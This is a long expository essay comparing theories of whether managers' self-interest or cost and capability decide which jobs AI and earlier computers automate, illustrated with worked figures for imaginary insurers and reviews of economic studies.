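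The two mixed cases lean towards whoever controls computing because that control had the stronger effect in the earlier research Pinsonneault and Kraemer relied on. The other half of their framework, how easily software can do the work, comes from the efficiency view. They wrote in 1993, when software could take over little beyond structured tasks. If AI can now handle a disputed claim as well as a routine one, the deputies' judgement protects them less, and who chooses the system matters more.

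Pinsonneault and Kraemer's framework also does not cover who would cut the job of the head of claims in the insurance example. As a department head, she ranks above middle managers and is among the people who gain from cutting their jobs.

Control over computing also does not determine when the cuts come. In the one company that Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied themselves, top managers had most of the necessary systems for some time and began cutting only after deregulation brought in competitors. Kraemer and colleagues generalised from this in 1995, writing that middle management normally grows and usually shrinks only after a large outside shock.

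### Why a manager wants staff, and how she becomes hard to replace

The framework assumes that managers pursue their own interests and that their superiors let them. Agency theory explains why superiors might. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose 1976 theory of the firm became the standard account, started with a manager who owns the whole business. If he hires an assistant he does not need, he pays the whole cost. If he owns 5% of the shares, he pays 5% of the cost and the other shareholders pay the rest. The other shareholders can monitor him, and he can offer guarantees of good behaviour, but both cost money and neither works perfectly. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the cost of the monitoring and guarantees plus the remaining loss.

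Sensible owners will therefore put up with some self-interest from managers. If an unnecessary deputy costs £60,000 and finding out that she is unnecessary costs £80,000, the company is better off not looking. This would explain how a manager could protect the deputy's post for years in a well-run company.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, proposed in 1963 that managers value spending on staff for its own sake, a motive he called expense preference. *Regulation Deregulation and Managerial Behavior* (1996) describes it as a taste for spending more on staff numbers, salaries and perquisites, which is the simplest form of empire building.

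Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a manager who spends the company's money on things that are worth more under her than under anyone else, so that replacing her becomes expensive. They apply the idea mainly to chief executives but argue that it fits anyone who values their job. For example, a secretary can keep computer files that nobody else could easily figure out, and a plant manager can always be halfway through a project that only he can finish. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) likewise model a divisional manager who entrenches herself to make the company less likely to sell her division.

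In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager invests an amount *I* in a project. The project brings in *αB*(*I*) if she runs it and a smaller amount, *α*′*B*(*I*), if a successor does. Her pay, *w*, rises with the gap between the two. If she owns a fraction *θ* of the firm and each unit of investment costs *p*, she chooses *I* to maximise

*θ*[*αB*(*I*) − *pI*] + (1 − *θ*)*w*

The part in square brackets is what the project is worth to the company. The manager spends more than the amount that is best for the company, because a little spending beyond that point costs her almost nothing through her shares but still widens the gap between her and a successor.

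For example, suppose the head of claims commissions an AI system built around her own rules for settling claims. An investment of £*I* million brings in £2√*I* million under her and a fifth less under a successor. Her pay includes half the difference, and a bonus scheme gives her the equivalent of a 10% stake. The best investment for the company is £1 million, which brings in £2 million, but she does better by spending £3.61 million, which brings in £3.8 million. Her pay from the project then rises from £200,000 to £380,000, while the company's gain before paying her falls from £1 million to £190,000. Once the money is spent, the company is still better off keeping her, because a successor would bring in only £3.04 million. Shleifer and Vishny stress that a manager can waste a great deal of the owners' money to secure a fairly small gain.

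Shleifer and Vishny add that hiring people does not entrench a manager, because her successor can easily fire them. To entrench her, an investment has to be one that the company could not sell without a large loss. A head of claims with the taste for staff that Williamson describes would fight the plan to automate the clerks' jobs. One who behaved as Shleifer and Vishny predict would be happy to replace all eighty clerks, as long as the new system was hard to run without her. She should prefer custom-built software to a standard product, which a successor could run equally well.

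Personal loyalty can have the same effect as custom software. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films for Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States. By the same logic, a head of claims whose best clerks would leave with her has a reason to keep those clerks, even if software could do their work for less.

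### What would count against the view

A critic could say that the decision-rights view fits any outcome. If a company cuts its middle managers, the view's supporters can say that top managers controlled the computers, and if it hires more, they can say that middle managers did. Shleifer and Vishny make a similar complaint about the theory that managers simply do as they please. Evidence could hardly refute that theory, they say, because it amounts to saying that managers like whatever we see them doing.

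The criticism is fair when researchers infer who was in charge from the result. They can avoid it by recording, before a system arrives, who will choose it and what that person stands to gain. Markus proposed something similar, comparing who held information before a system with who would hold it if everyone used the system as designed, to identify likely resisters in advance. In her own two cases, though, she reconstructed the history afterwards.

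The clearest test would compare companies that move authority over software from their divisions to head office with companies that do the reverse. If Pinsonneault and Kraemer are right, then among companies under similar pressure to cut costs, the number of middle managers should fall in the first group and rise in the second. If both groups cut managers at the same rate, control over computing does not have the effect they claim. Within a single company, if managers with a say over technology lose their jobs as often as comparable colleagues without one, they are either not trying to protect their jobs or not succeeding.

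Economists have already tested Williamson's claim in this way. If managers hire people for their own satisfaction, firms that face little competition should employ more people than would maximise profit. Two early studies supported this, but Smirlock and Marshall (1983), in *Monopoly Power and Expense-Preference Behavior*, presented evidence against it. The 1996 study of banks found that the behaviour weakened after deregulation. These mixed results at least show that the claim can fail a test.

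Researchers also have to specify in advance which interest they mean. Otherwise they can attribute either choice by the head of claims to self-interest, calling it entrenchment if she automates her clerks' jobs and empire building if she keeps them. They have to find out who made the decision, because the person who signed the contract may not have. If the chief executive signs whatever she proposes, as he may in Aghion and Tirole's model, a study that treats him as the decision-maker would attribute her choices to him.

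## The efficiency view: cost and capability set the order

Economists who take the efficiency view accept that managers act in their own interest. But they argue that a machine is usually either much cheaper than a person at a task or unable to do it at all, so managers have little room to change which jobs are automated first.

### When the machine becomes cheaper

These economists break jobs down into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine can do each one at lower cost. Autor, Levy and Murnane used this approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) to explain how computers had changed American jobs. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as the Jacquard loom did in 1801 when it wove patterns from punched cards. Bookkeepers' calculations are also routine. Other tasks are hard to automate because people can do them but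 cannot state the rules. The article's examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

Suppose a clerk costs £20 an hour and checks ten claim forms an hour, so each form costs £2. A computer can check a form for £8, and that price halves every two years. The company keeps the clerk for four years, until the computer's price falls to £2, and then switches. A deputy who costs £40 an hour spends half an hour on each disputed claim, so each one costs £20. Automating the deputy's work could save far more per claim, but nobody can write down the rules for it, so the computer cannot do it at any price. The company therefore automates the clerk's routine work first, even though it costs less than the deputy's.

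In the formal model, computers and routine labour are perfect substitutes, and output is

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ *N*ᵝ

where *R* is routine labour, *C* is computing, *N* is non-routine labour and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. The falling price of computing drives everything else, and by the authors' account it had fallen more than a trillion-fold. Take *β* as one half. With four units of routine work and one of non-routine work, output is 2, and an extra unit of non-routine work adds output at a rate of 1. If cheap computers raise the routine total to nine, output is 3 and the rate is 1.5. The non-routine worker has become half as valuable again without doing anything differently.

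Autor and his co-authors classified managing and coordinating other people as non-routine tasks. In their model, computers therefore replace the clerk and make the head of claims more valuable, which is also the outcome she would choose for herself.

Autor and colleagues tested the model by matching official descriptions of what each American occupation involved to samples of workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, and the industries that computerised fastest moved away from it most. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the same comparison showed only small and statistically insignificant shifts. The move away from routine work also appeared among workers with the same education and within single occupations. They estimate that the model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Office politics would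 have to work the same way in many firms to produce this pattern. But the data do not record who chose the computers, and managers protecting themselves would have produced much the same results.

Computers can now do work without explicit rules, such as driving through city traffic and reading handwriting, and AI can learn to settle disputed claims from past examples. The deputies' work can therefore be automated at a price too, and at £20 a claim it is attractive to automate. Suppose AI can settle a disputed claim for £40 and its price also halves every two years. A disinterested owner would switch after two years, when the AI matches the deputies' cost. A head of claims who wants to keep her deputies might hold out until the AI costs only £15, but that would delay the switch by just ten months. Even if she insisted on halving the cost, the delay would be two years.

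The best argument for ignoring managers' interests is that a bias worth 25% of the cost, though large in any one year, soon disappears if prices fall quickly. The argument is weaker where prices fall slowly, and it fails if a manager would refuse to automate at any price. A ten-month delay may also be enough to change the order if two kinds of work become cheaper to automate at about the same time.

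A firm that automates tasks may also create new ones. In the simplest version of the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), automation reduces employment, while new tasks that people do better than machines raise it. A claims department might, for instance, need somebody to investigate photographs that claimants have forged with AI. Whether its deputies still have jobs depends on both the automation and the new tasks.

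### Which problems the AI can solve

The task model does not explain why a firm needs managers. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gives one explanation. It is hard to work out in advance who can solve a particular problem, so workers learn to deal with the common problems and pass the rest up to somebody who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924, writing that routine details "never get up to us."

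Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put AI into this kind of hierarchy. In their model each worker takes on one problem at a time and can solve a share *z* of them alone. If she cannot solve one, she asks a "solver", who spends a fraction *h* of a worker's time per problem on each request, whether or not he knows the answer. One solver can therefore support *n* workers, where

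*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

If the clerks can settle 80% of claims alone and a team leader answers a question in half the time a clerk spends on a claim, each leader can support ten clerks, as in the insurance company. If the leader can settle 95% of claims, the eleven of them settle 9.5 claims in the time a clerk spends on one, compared with 8.95 if they worked separately. The team settles more because the leader works only on the claims the clerks can't settle.

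The same arithmetic gives AI's effect on the department's eighty clerks and eight team leaders, if the number of claims stays the same and the software can recognise which claims it can settle.

| What the AI does | Clerks needed | Team leaders needed | Clerks per leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Settles the easiest 60% of claims | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Answers half the clerks' questions | 80 | 4 | 20 |
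| Settles only claims that defeat the leaders too | 80 | 8 | 10 |

If the AI settles the easy claims, forty-eight clerks lose their jobs and no team leader does, because the remaining clerks still pass the same number of difficult claims to the team leaders. An outsider would probably suspect the managers of looking after themselves. If the AI answers the clerks' questions, half of the team leaders lose their jobs and all the clerks keep theirs. With a third kind of AI, more claims are settled and nobody loses a job.

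Ide and Talamàs study AI's effects across a whole economy. They compare "basic" AI, which knows as much as people who were workers before it arrived, with "advanced" AI, which knows as much as people who were solvers. Basic AI takes over routine work. The most knowledgeable solvers move to supervising it, and some of the better workers become solvers in their place. The least knowledgeable workers lose because they now compete with AI and get help from less able people than before. Advanced AI pushes the weakest solvers into routine work, while the least and the most knowledgeable people both gain.

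The gains also differ among managers. Suppose basic AI can settle 80% of claims and is so plentiful that renting an AI agent costs exactly what it produces alone, 0.8 of a claim. A team leader who can settle 95% of claims and supervises ten agents gets 9.5 claims settled for a rent of 8. That leaves her 1.5, more than the 0.95 she would produce alone. A leader who can settle only 85% would be left with 0.5 and would do better alone. A weak team leader therefore has a reason to oppose an AI that a strong one in the same post would welcome.

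If the AI can only advise, for technical or legal reasons, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most, because it helps them without competing for their work. It does compete with the experts who used to advise them. Total output is lower than with AI that can work by itself. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more problems than people and AI agents can work on, so nobody in their economy is unemployed. But a real insurer with a fixed number of claims may dismiss the clerks.

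Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, who helped build this theory, reported in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the first empirical studies had confirmed many of its main implications, but most of the evidence comes from firms without AI. The theory also assumes that all knowledge lies on one scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption. An AI might handle a complicated medical claim but miss a fraud that a new clerk would notice. Such an AI doesn't fit the role of either a junior or a senior worker, and a firm may want people and AI in the same hierarchy because each can solve problems the other can't.

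Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) add in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that AI makes mistakes only people with the right knowledge can spot. If AI takes over the workers' tasks, firms in their model hire fewer but better-qualified juniors, partly to check its output. If AI helps workers do their own tasks, or is used at the expert level, firms can hire less knowledgeable juniors. In all these cases, the number of workers per expert falls at first and rises only once the AI is good enough. Firms therefore have reason to keep their senior staff in the early years, and Xu and colleagues warn against removing organizational layers too soon.

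In this model, the firm chooses the most profitable use of AI, but in practice a manager might make the choice. At an insurer, for example, the head of claims could buy software that settles claims, which threatens clerks' jobs, or software that answers clerks' questions, which threatens team leaders' jobs. If the two are about equally profitable, cost does not determine which one she buys.

### Flatter firms without selfish managers

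*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee et al., July 2026) is the fullest attempt to derive what happens to managers from cost alone. It models a firm with layers of managers above a layer of workers, where AI can replace anyone at any level. The firm gives each task to the person or AI with the lowest risk-adjusted cost. Loyalty plays no part in the decision, and nobody in the firm can influence it.

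Managers cost more the higher they are and the more layers the firm has. In a firm with *D* managerial layers, an employee at each level costs (1 + *r*₀*D*) times as much as one at the level below. The insurance company's claims department has three managerial layers. If a clerk costs £30,000 and *r*₀ is 0.1, a team leader costs £39,000, a deputy £50,700 and the head of claims about £65,900. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the cost of AI rises no more steeply than this from one level to the next, and that a more skilled worker raises the wage bill by at least as much as a more capable AI raises running costs.

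Two of their results concern managers. The first is that AI can make the cheapest form of the firm flatter, with fewer layers of management. If the number of ordinary workers stays the same, the remaining managers must supervise more people on average. The claims department's spans of control are four, two and ten, which average 4.3 (a geometric mean, since the spans multiply). If it abolished the deputies and had all eight team leaders report to the head, the spans would be eight and ten, averaging 8.9.

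But this result depends on Banerjee and colleagues' strong assumption that, once AI is available, removing a layer does not raise costs for any firm with more layers than would be best without AI. To show that firms actually become flatter, they have to assume that removing a layer lowers costs for the firm that was best without AI, which is very close to assuming the conclusion. Their formula also implies that abolishing the deputies would cut the cost of the head of claims from about £65,900 to £43,200 with the clerks' pay unchanged, even though she would have more people to supervise. Farach (2026) adds in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* that spans cannot widen indefinitely if some decisions always take up a manager's time.

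Banerjee and colleagues' second result is that the pressure to replace people with AI can peak in the middle of the hierarchy. Replacing someone saves more towards the top, where people cost most, but it is also harder there because senior people carry responsibility for strategy, compliance and the firm's reputation. They measure this pressure by multiplying the saving by a score for how feasible the replacement is, which gives an index and not a probability.

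Suppose that replacing the head of claims would save £30,000, a deputy £20,000, a team leader £12,000 and a clerk £8,000, and that the feasibility scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying each saving by its feasibility score gives an index of 3,000 for the head, 10,000 for a deputy, 8,400 for a team leader and 6,400 for a clerk. The deputies are the most exposed, even though the calculation takes no account of managers' self-interest.

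Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their cost equations do not produce this pattern. They assume that feasibility rises quickly enough just below the top and too slowly further down, and different feasibility scores would put the peak elsewhere. They do not claim that middle managers are always the most vulnerable, and they have not tested the model on real firms.

They leave out who has the authority to decide, which matters most for the feasibility scores. In a real company somebody has to judge whether a post carries too much responsibility to automate, often the person who holds the post or her manager. If the head of claims persuades the compliance department that replacing the deputies is risky and their score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, their index falls to 6,000 and the team leaders move to the top of the list. A researcher who took that score as given would conclude that cost and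 risk had set the order. So the paper shows that a firm can become flatter, or employ fewer people in its middle ranks, without any self-interest, but it cannot show that self-interest played no part in a particular case.

The models also differ on which clerks are at risk. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, skilled workers cost more, so a given AI undercuts them first. In Ide and Talamàs's model, basic AI harms the least knowledgeable workers. The results differ mostly because Banerjee and colleagues hold the task fixed, so a better clerk costs more without producing more, whereas Ide and Talamàs let a better clerk solve more problems. A company would need to know how much its better clerks contribute before it could apply either model.

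### Expensive workers first

Labor costs can also include rents, which are the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what they could earn elsewhere for reasons other than skill or unpleasant conditions. Rents may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or employers paying extra to get people to work harder. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to the task model. A firm in their model compares the cost of the machine with the full wage, including the rent, so if a machine can do two tasks equally well, the firm has more to gain from automating the one with the higher rent.

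Suppose two workers each produce one unit an hour. One earns the market wage of £15, and the other earns 35% more, £20.25, because of a union agreement. A machine makes a unit for £18, so the firm replaces the second worker and saves £2.25 an hour. The worker moves to a job that produces £15 of output an hour, so the economy has spent £18 on a machine to free up £15 of labour. It loses £3 an hour even though the firm has cut its costs.

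Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. If firms had automated high-rent jobs, wages should have fallen most among the better paid members of each group of workers exposed to automation. They found the largest effects between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also measured rents more directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, wage losses after layoffs, and quit rates (workers seldom leave a job that overpays them). On average, the jobs that automation eliminated had paid about 35% more than the workers' next best option. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, and that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of this gain.

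An economist who holds the efficiency view would read these figures as cost-cutting, since overpaid workers make a task more expensive. A labour process writer might read them as the result of a fight over control. Workers often win rents through a union or through knowledge of the work that the employer lacks, and automation takes away both advantages. Braverman saw the two motives as compatible, but they lead to different predictions when the cheapest option is not the one that gives managers the most control.

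Researchers could separate the cost and control explanations by comparing jobs that pay the same premium for different reasons. Some workers earn more because of a licensing rule, which gives them little say over how they work, and others because only they know how to do the job. If firms care only about cost, they should automate both kinds of job equally often when the machines cost the same. If they want control, they should start with the second kind. Researchers could also look for firms that regularly buy a machine costing £21 a unit to replace a worker paid £20.25. Wages would be hard pressed to explain that pattern, though a single purchase proves little, because the firm may expect the machine to get cheaper or want protection against strikes. A third test is to look at workers who accept a pay cut to £17 but keep control over their methods. If the machine costs £18, a firm that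 only wants to save money should keep them.

These tests would not work well where an employer pays workers a premium because it cannot see how hard they are working. Software that monitored the clerks would give the company more control and also lower its costs, because it could then cut their pay without replacing any of them.

Managers can earn rents too. Suppose the head of claims earns £81,000 and could get £60,000 elsewhere. Under the cost rule, her job should be at greater risk than a colleague's equally automatable job that pays the market rate. If companies eliminated overpaid clerks' jobs but kept equally overpaid managers whose work a machine could do just as cheaply, cost could not explain the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo group workers by demographic characteristics, not by their say over technology, so their estimates do not show whether companies have done this.

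## What each view predicts, worked through for one company

The three views are easiest to compare by working out what each predicts one company will do with the same piece of software. The company here is an imaginary American insurer, and its figures are invented. It has a simpler hierarchy than the head of claims' employer: a chief executive, a director of claims, four middle managers, and forty clerks, ten to each manager. AI could do each middle manager's job for $90,000 a year less than the manager costs, and each clerk's job for $30,000 less.

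Whoever decides keeps 10% of any saving, through a bonus or shares, and loses $5,000 a year in pay or status for each subordinate's post that disappears. She automates a post when her share of the saving exceeds her private loss:

*sS* > *L*

where *s* is her share, *S* is the saving and *L* is her loss. Dividing the loss by the share gives the smallest saving that would persuade her, which is $5,000 ÷ 0.10 = $50,000.

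### Three deciders

If the director decides, each middle manager's post brings her $9,000 and costs her $5,000, so she cuts all four. A clerk's post would bring her $3,000 and cost her $5,000, so she keeps the forty clerks. The company saves $360,000 a year out of a possible $1.56 million. (The AI also has to answer the clerks' questions, or the director will spend her days on them.)

A middle manager would likewise gain $3,000 and lose $5,000 by automating each clerk's job, so she keeps her clerks. She would gain $9,000 by automating her own job but lose a position worth $150,000, so she keeps that too. Keeping the clerks is empire building, and keeping her own job is shielding. A chief executive who loses nothing from a smaller headcount gains from both kinds of cut and makes both.

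Labour process theorists would say that this calculation leaves out control. If taking over the clerks' knowledge is worth more than $2,000 a year per clerk to the middle manager, she automates their work without anyone pushing her. But nobody can observe what control is worth to her, and a large enough figure would explain any choice she made.

Economists who take the efficiency view expect all three deciders to end up making much the same choice. An insurer that keeps forty clerks it doesn't need pays $1.2 million more a year than a rival that automates their work, and sooner or later an owner or a competitor will make the director change her mind.

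### Adding pressure

Suppose the chief executive tells the middle managers to use AI, and refusing adds 15 percentage points to a manager's risk of losing her $150,000 job, an expected loss of $22,500. If she automates the work of all ten clerks, she now gains $30,000 from the saving and avoids that $22,500 loss. The total benefit of $52,500 exceeds the $50,000 she loses by automating, so she automates, even though the software and its price haven't changed.

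The margin is small. She would refuse at 13 points. A manager with twenty clerks would also refuse, because her private losses would be twice as large and the threat the same. The first manager might also do only the minimum. If automating three clerks' work satisfies the chief executive, it costs her a net $6,000 and removes the whole risk. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of a 2026 working paper by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, calls this kind of token compliance "symbolic adoption".

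Narayandas and Zhang also describe the private loss in more detail than as a sum per subordinate. A manager may lose influence over people and budgets, lose discretion to analysts or algorithms, or be left monitoring rather than deciding. Narayandas and Zhang propose reducing the loss, for instance by letting her override the system and credibly promising her a new role. If these measures halved the loss to $2,500 per clerk, the middle manager would automate without any threat.

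### How realistic the numbers are

Most managers would receive far less than 10% of the saving. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated that American chief executives' wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, or about 0.3%.

The $5,000 loss also looks too high if it counts only pay. In *Testing Models of Hierarchy*, Smeets and Warzynski (2006) used the personnel records of a large European manufacturer, which show who reported to whom. Between 1997 and 2001, the average team had about 28 people, and managers with teams twice that size earned 2.8% more. On a salary of $150,000, that is $4,200 for 28 extra people, or $150 each.

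The two errors nearly cancel out. With a share of 0.325% and a loss of $150, the director would need a saving of at least about $46,000, close to the original $50,000, so she still cuts the managers and keeps the clerks. But this calculation combines an old American estimate for chief executives with pay data from one European firm. A director's share is probably smaller than a chief executive's, and if hers were half as large, she would need a saving of about $92,000 and would cut nobody.

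The sums are also now so small that a little pressure would outweigh them. Losing ten clerks costs the middle manager $1,500 in pay and brings her $975, a net loss of $525, so she would automate if refusing raised her risk of losing her job by about 0.4 percentage points. Whether managers resist automation for long therefore depends mostly on what they stand to lose besides pay.

Promotion is one possible reason for a manager to want to keep her clerks. Smeets and Warzynski found that a manager with a team twice the average size had a 0.07 percentage point higher chance of becoming a middle manager each month, compared with an average chance of 0.24%. They think the firm was learning who managed well and giving those people larger teams. If so, losing clerks to software would not necessarily harm a manager's prospects.

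The weakest assumption is that the chief executive is indifferent to headcount. *Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations* (Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás, 2002) cites many studies of top managers in which the elasticity of pay to firm size is about 0.25, so running a firm half as large goes with about 16% less pay. Two studies that included middle managers put the elasticity near 0.005, or about a third of 1% less pay. The chief executive can replace clerks without worrying about his pay if the board judges size by sales, but he may have more to lose than anyone below him if it judges size by staff.

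### Juniors first, for several reasons

The example so far assumes that the AI can do both jobs. If it does the clerks' work well and the managers' work badly, the predictions change.

| Who decides | AI can do both jobs | AI can do only the clerks' work |
|---|---|---|
| **Chief executive** | Cuts managers and clerks | Cuts clerks |
| **Director** | Cuts managers | Cuts nobody |
| **Middle manager, no pressure** | Cuts nobody | Cuts nobody |
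| **Middle manager under pressure** | Cuts clerks | Cuts clerks |

Clerks lose their jobs and managers keep theirs in three of the eight cases. In one, the chief executive has no personal stake in which jobs go, and the software can do only junior work. In another, the software could replace the middle manager more profitably than her clerks, but she does not point this out. An outsider who knows only which jobs were cut cannot tell these cases apart. Cuts to middle managers would not prove that a self-interested director was in charge either, because Banerjee and colleagues can explain the same cuts by costs and feasibility alone.

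Rost and Stephany list four other explanations for fewer juniors, none of which needs a self-interested manager either. AI may make each junior so productive that a firm needs fewer of them, or it may take over their simpler tasks. Firms may expect more senior skills from the juniors they still hire. Experienced staff may also supervise AI instead of junior colleagues.

A manager may leave AI unused for reasons unrelated to her own job. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a manager choosing which worker to replace with an AI that works as effectively as a person and whose effort costs the same. Because replacing a worker doesn't reduce the cost of effort, she considers whether the workers will put in the effort and how well they monitor one another. She may find it best not to use all the AI she has.

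In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) forecast that AI will replace workers at large white-collar firms from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". These firms hire juniors every year to replace people who leave or are promoted. Once AI can do entry-level work cheaply, most firms will hire fewer juniors before they dismiss anyone. As AI learns to handle longer tasks, firms will cut more senior jobs, perhaps quickly after a recession or a bad quarter, until only the top executives remain. Eventually some boards may replace those executives too.

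A hiring freeze mainly shrinks a company's lowest ranks, even if AI does every job equally well. Suppose four of the imaginary insurer's clerks leave each year, and every second year a clerk replaces a middle manager who leaves. After four years without hiring, the company has twenty-two clerks and still has four middle managers.

Drago and Laine rely mainly on competition, since they expect firms that keep their people to lose to firms that don't. Their view is close to the efficiency view, except that they think top executives would naturally choose to spare themselves. Their forecast fits the insurer if the chief executive decides throughout. He cuts the clerks while AI can do only clerks' work, and the managers once it can do theirs. If the director decided, nobody would go at first, and later the managers would go before the clerks. The forecast therefore requires either that top executives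 make the decisions or that competition is strong enough to force the cuts whatever everyone below them prefers. Drago and Laine say that inertia, sceptical leaders, unions and regulation, among other things, could slow the process. Early evidence for the forecast is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported payroll data covering about one in six American workers. The occupations most exposed to AI shrank by only 0.2% in the year to April 2026, but the gap between age groups was widening.

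### What would tell the views apart

The most useful evidence would show whether the order of automation changes when the decision-maker or the pressure changes but the technology does not. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the allocation of work stays the same as long as the ranking of risk-adjusted costs does. If they are right, an insurer that moves the decision from the director to the chief executive, with the same software at the same price, should keep automating the same jobs. On the decision-rights view, the clerks who were safe under the director would now be at risk.

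Rost and Stephany's experiment varied the work but not who made the decision. They could hardly have compared deciders by rank, because in an earlier round of the same survey fewer than 3% of respondents were team or project leaders. A better test would ask chief executives, department heads and team leaders about the same tasks, though it would still record only what they said they would do.

The company Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe cut its middle managers only after deregulation, when the pressure on it had changed but its technology was much the same. This fits the case of the insurer's middle manager, who automates only when refusing becomes dangerous. But new competitors may also have reduced the managers' work, in which case cost would explain the cuts.

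A change in the order would not prove that anyone was protecting a job, either. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models an executive who runs two divisions, one with an established product and one developing a new product. The new division's manager knows how far customers' tastes have shifted, but he favours his own division. The executive can set the firm's strategy herself or leave it to him. Either way, she decides where to install a fixed number of machines. The machines' output does not suffer if the strategy is wrong for the division they are in.

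In the simplest case, the manager of the new division cares only about that division, and the executive has not yet installed any machines. If he sets the strategy, it suits his division perfectly, and the old division has on average a one-in-three chance of low productivity. If she sets it without knowing what he knows, the chance is about 15% in the new division and 6% in the old one. She therefore automates the old division first when he sets the strategy and the new one first when she does, even though she wants only profit and no manager's job is at stake.

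Dogan and colleagues also find that the more automation the executive can install, the more she gains by taking decisions back from the manager. This resembles Leavitt and Whisler's 1958 forecast that computers would strengthen the top of organisations. Researchers who survey firms and find that centralised ones automate more might therefore conclude that centralisation caused the automation, when automation caused the centralisation. They would do better to look for companies where authority moved for an unrelated reason, such as a retirement, and check whether the jobs spared were ones the new decision-maker had a personal reason to keep.

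Four questions remain in dispute:

1. Does the order of automation change with the person who decides, when the technology is the same?

2. How much pressure do owners and competitors put on managers, and how quickly? The insurer's middle manager gives way at 15 points of extra risk but not at 13, and if real managers give way at less than one, their private interests may delay automation without changing much else.

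3. What do managers do when they believe that jobs are at stake? Merritt and colleagues found that managers who had watched a video about AI displacing workers planned to adopt less AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they also planned to employ fewer people. The insurer's managers, who keep clerks whenever they reject the software, would not do that.

4. Have companies kept certain people because a machine could not do their work as cheaply, or because those people had a say in what the machine would do? The question applies to senior staff who have kept their jobs since 2022, and also to the people whose job is now to check the AI.

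## What earlier computers and robots did to managers' jobs

Computers have been able to do part of a manager's work since the 1950s, so there is a long record of what happened to managers' jobs before AI. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the Harvard Business Review that by the 1980s computers would take over most of the routine decisions and messages that occupied middle managers, and that companies would then need far fewer middle managers.

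Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe forecasts of this kind, in which top managers bypass middle managers and make more of the decisions themselves. The organization would change from a pyramid to an hourglass shape, with hardly anyone in the middle. Most of the remaining middle managers would do more routine work, and their jobs would become more like those of supervisors, while a few would move up into jobs with more scope.

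Thirty years later, many people thought this was happening. In 1988 Business Week estimated that computers had eliminated almost a third of America's middle-management jobs, about two million, and the management writer Peter Drucker expected more than 60% of middle managers to go within a decade. Middle managers did lose their jobs more often than other workers. They made up 5 to 8% of the workforce but 17% of dismissals between 1989 and 1991, according to figures cited in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 2002). However, companies also faced a recession and foreign competition in those years, and might have cut managers even without computers.

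### Sixteen studies that pointed both ways

In a 1993 article, Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies of how computers had affected middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Only half looked directly at the number of managers. The others examined where decisions were made or what managers did all day, and the reviewers inferred the effect on the number of managers from that.

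Some of the evidence for a decline came from Whisler himself, who reported in 1970 on interviews at nineteen insurance companies where computers had reduced the number of management levels and moved decisions upwards. Another study tracked two divisions that handled pay and benefits as they merged. After they began to use computer conferencing, they had fewer middle managers in charge of staff and more specialists higher up, but the same total number of people. Across the American economy between 1975 and 1985, industries that invested more in computers employed fewer managers and more sales workers, though the full effect took up to five years to appear.

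Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Robey's 1981 study of eight organisations in five countries is on the list of studies that imply a decline, yet most of the eight did not change their formal structure. Computers mainly reinforced the existing distribution of authority, which is closer to what Kraemer and Dutton found in American cities.

Lee's 1964 study of a shoe manufacturer is one of the clearest on the other side. After the company computerised its merchandising and production planning, its clerical staff fell by 17% and its managerial staff rose by more than 22%. We would expect this pattern if managers automated their subordinates' jobs and protected their own, but Autor and colleagues' model predicts it even if nobody protects their job. One of the departments Lee studied was data processing, which may have needed more managers once it had more computers to run.

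Other studies found taller hierarchies. Meyer (1968) examined 254 city, county and state governments and found that those with automated systems had more levels of management. Blau and colleagues (1976) found more levels and more managers at computerised factories in New Jersey. Of the sixteen studies, only theirs comes close to examining who controlled the computers. Decisions moved down to plants that had their own computer, and up when the computer was at head office. Pinsonneault and Kraemer take the computer's location as a sign of who controlled it. That is reasonable for the 1970s, when computers were large and expensive to house, but a plant that already ran its own affairs was probably also more likely to get its own computer.

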